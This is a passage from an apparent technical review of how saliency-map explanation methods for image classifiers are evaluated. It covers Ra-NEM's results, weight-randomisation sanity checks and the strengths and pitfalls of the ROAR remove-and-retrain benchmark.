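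The reversed formula weakens the objection somewhat. If the evaluation removed the most important pixels first, as Petsiuk and colleagues do, the deletion half of the score measures something that Ra-NEM's loss never directly rewarded. A version of Ra-NEM trained with only noise as the replacement also scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt in the usual test with blur and zeros. The version trained with all three scored 0.468, so the rankings evidently don't rely on one particular replacement. Ra-NEM's fifth place on VGG16 also shows that training for a test doesn't guarantee a good score on it.

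Møller and colleagues also report, among other measures, the share of the image that must be set to zero before the predicted class changes. Ra-NEM needed 16.8% on ResNet-50 and 21.2% on ConvNeXt, compared with 24.2% and 43.8% for RISE. This is useful evidence because Ra-NEM was trained to find sufficient pixels, while changing the prediction requires finding necessary ones. However, the comparison included only one other method, integrated gradients, and left out several that scored higher than it on ResNet-50 faithfulness.

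Another measure is how little the map changes after slight noise is added to the image, and Ra-NEM had the best average. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a map depends on the model at all. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or layer by layer, and compares the new map with the original. The weights hold everything the model learned from its data, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized can't be explaining what the model learned.

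For Ra-NEM, the rank correlation between the two maps averaged 0.051 on 100 images, close to the 0 expected of unrelated maps. Positive and negative correlations partly cancel in this average, but all four values are small, ranging from −0.096 on ConvNeXt to 0.182 on VGG16. Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM's rankings depend on how the model works rather than on a shortcut such as outlining the main object.

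The test doesn't support the second part of that conclusion. Ra-NEM's masking network takes the classifier's hidden representations as input. If it had learned to use them only to outline objects, regardless of what the classifier relied on, randomising the classifier would still scramble the representations, remove the outlines and reduce the correlation to about zero. A more demanding test would train a new masking network for the randomised classifier. If its maps still outlined the same objects, they would reflect the images more than the classifier.

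A low correlation is also easy to achieve. Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.016, closer to zero than Ra-NEM's, although it was much less faithful. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, and that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn.

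The result of a randomisation test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals during the backward pass, both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. The test is only a minimum requirement, though failing it is a strong reason to distrust a map.

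### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion curves don't show whether the output fell because the model lost information or because the masked image looked strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these causes with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace a given share of them with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and train a new network from scratch on the altered data. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

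Their results with random rankings show how much retraining matters. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in the test images were replaced. A network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

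Under ROAR, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, clearly beat the random ranking. The test takes a lot of computation, requiring about 1,350 training runs for 18 methods, five levels of removal, three datasets and five repeats.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. If two features always agree and the original model uses only the first, removing that feature doesn't reduce the retrained model's accuracy, because the new model can learn to use the second. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they are evaluating a different model and that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. They test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop at that point. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more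 an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features than a test of one particular model.

The shape of the gaps can also mislead ROAR. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, which Jethani and colleagues noted also lets it decode predictions hidden in a mask. For example, a ranking that removes exactly the pixels of a goose leaves a goose-shaped hole, and a network trained on thousands of such images can learn to recognise the outline. Its accuracy would stay high, so ROAR would rate the ranking as poor. A less precise ranking that removed a circle covering the goose and some of the grass would destroy the outline and could score better.
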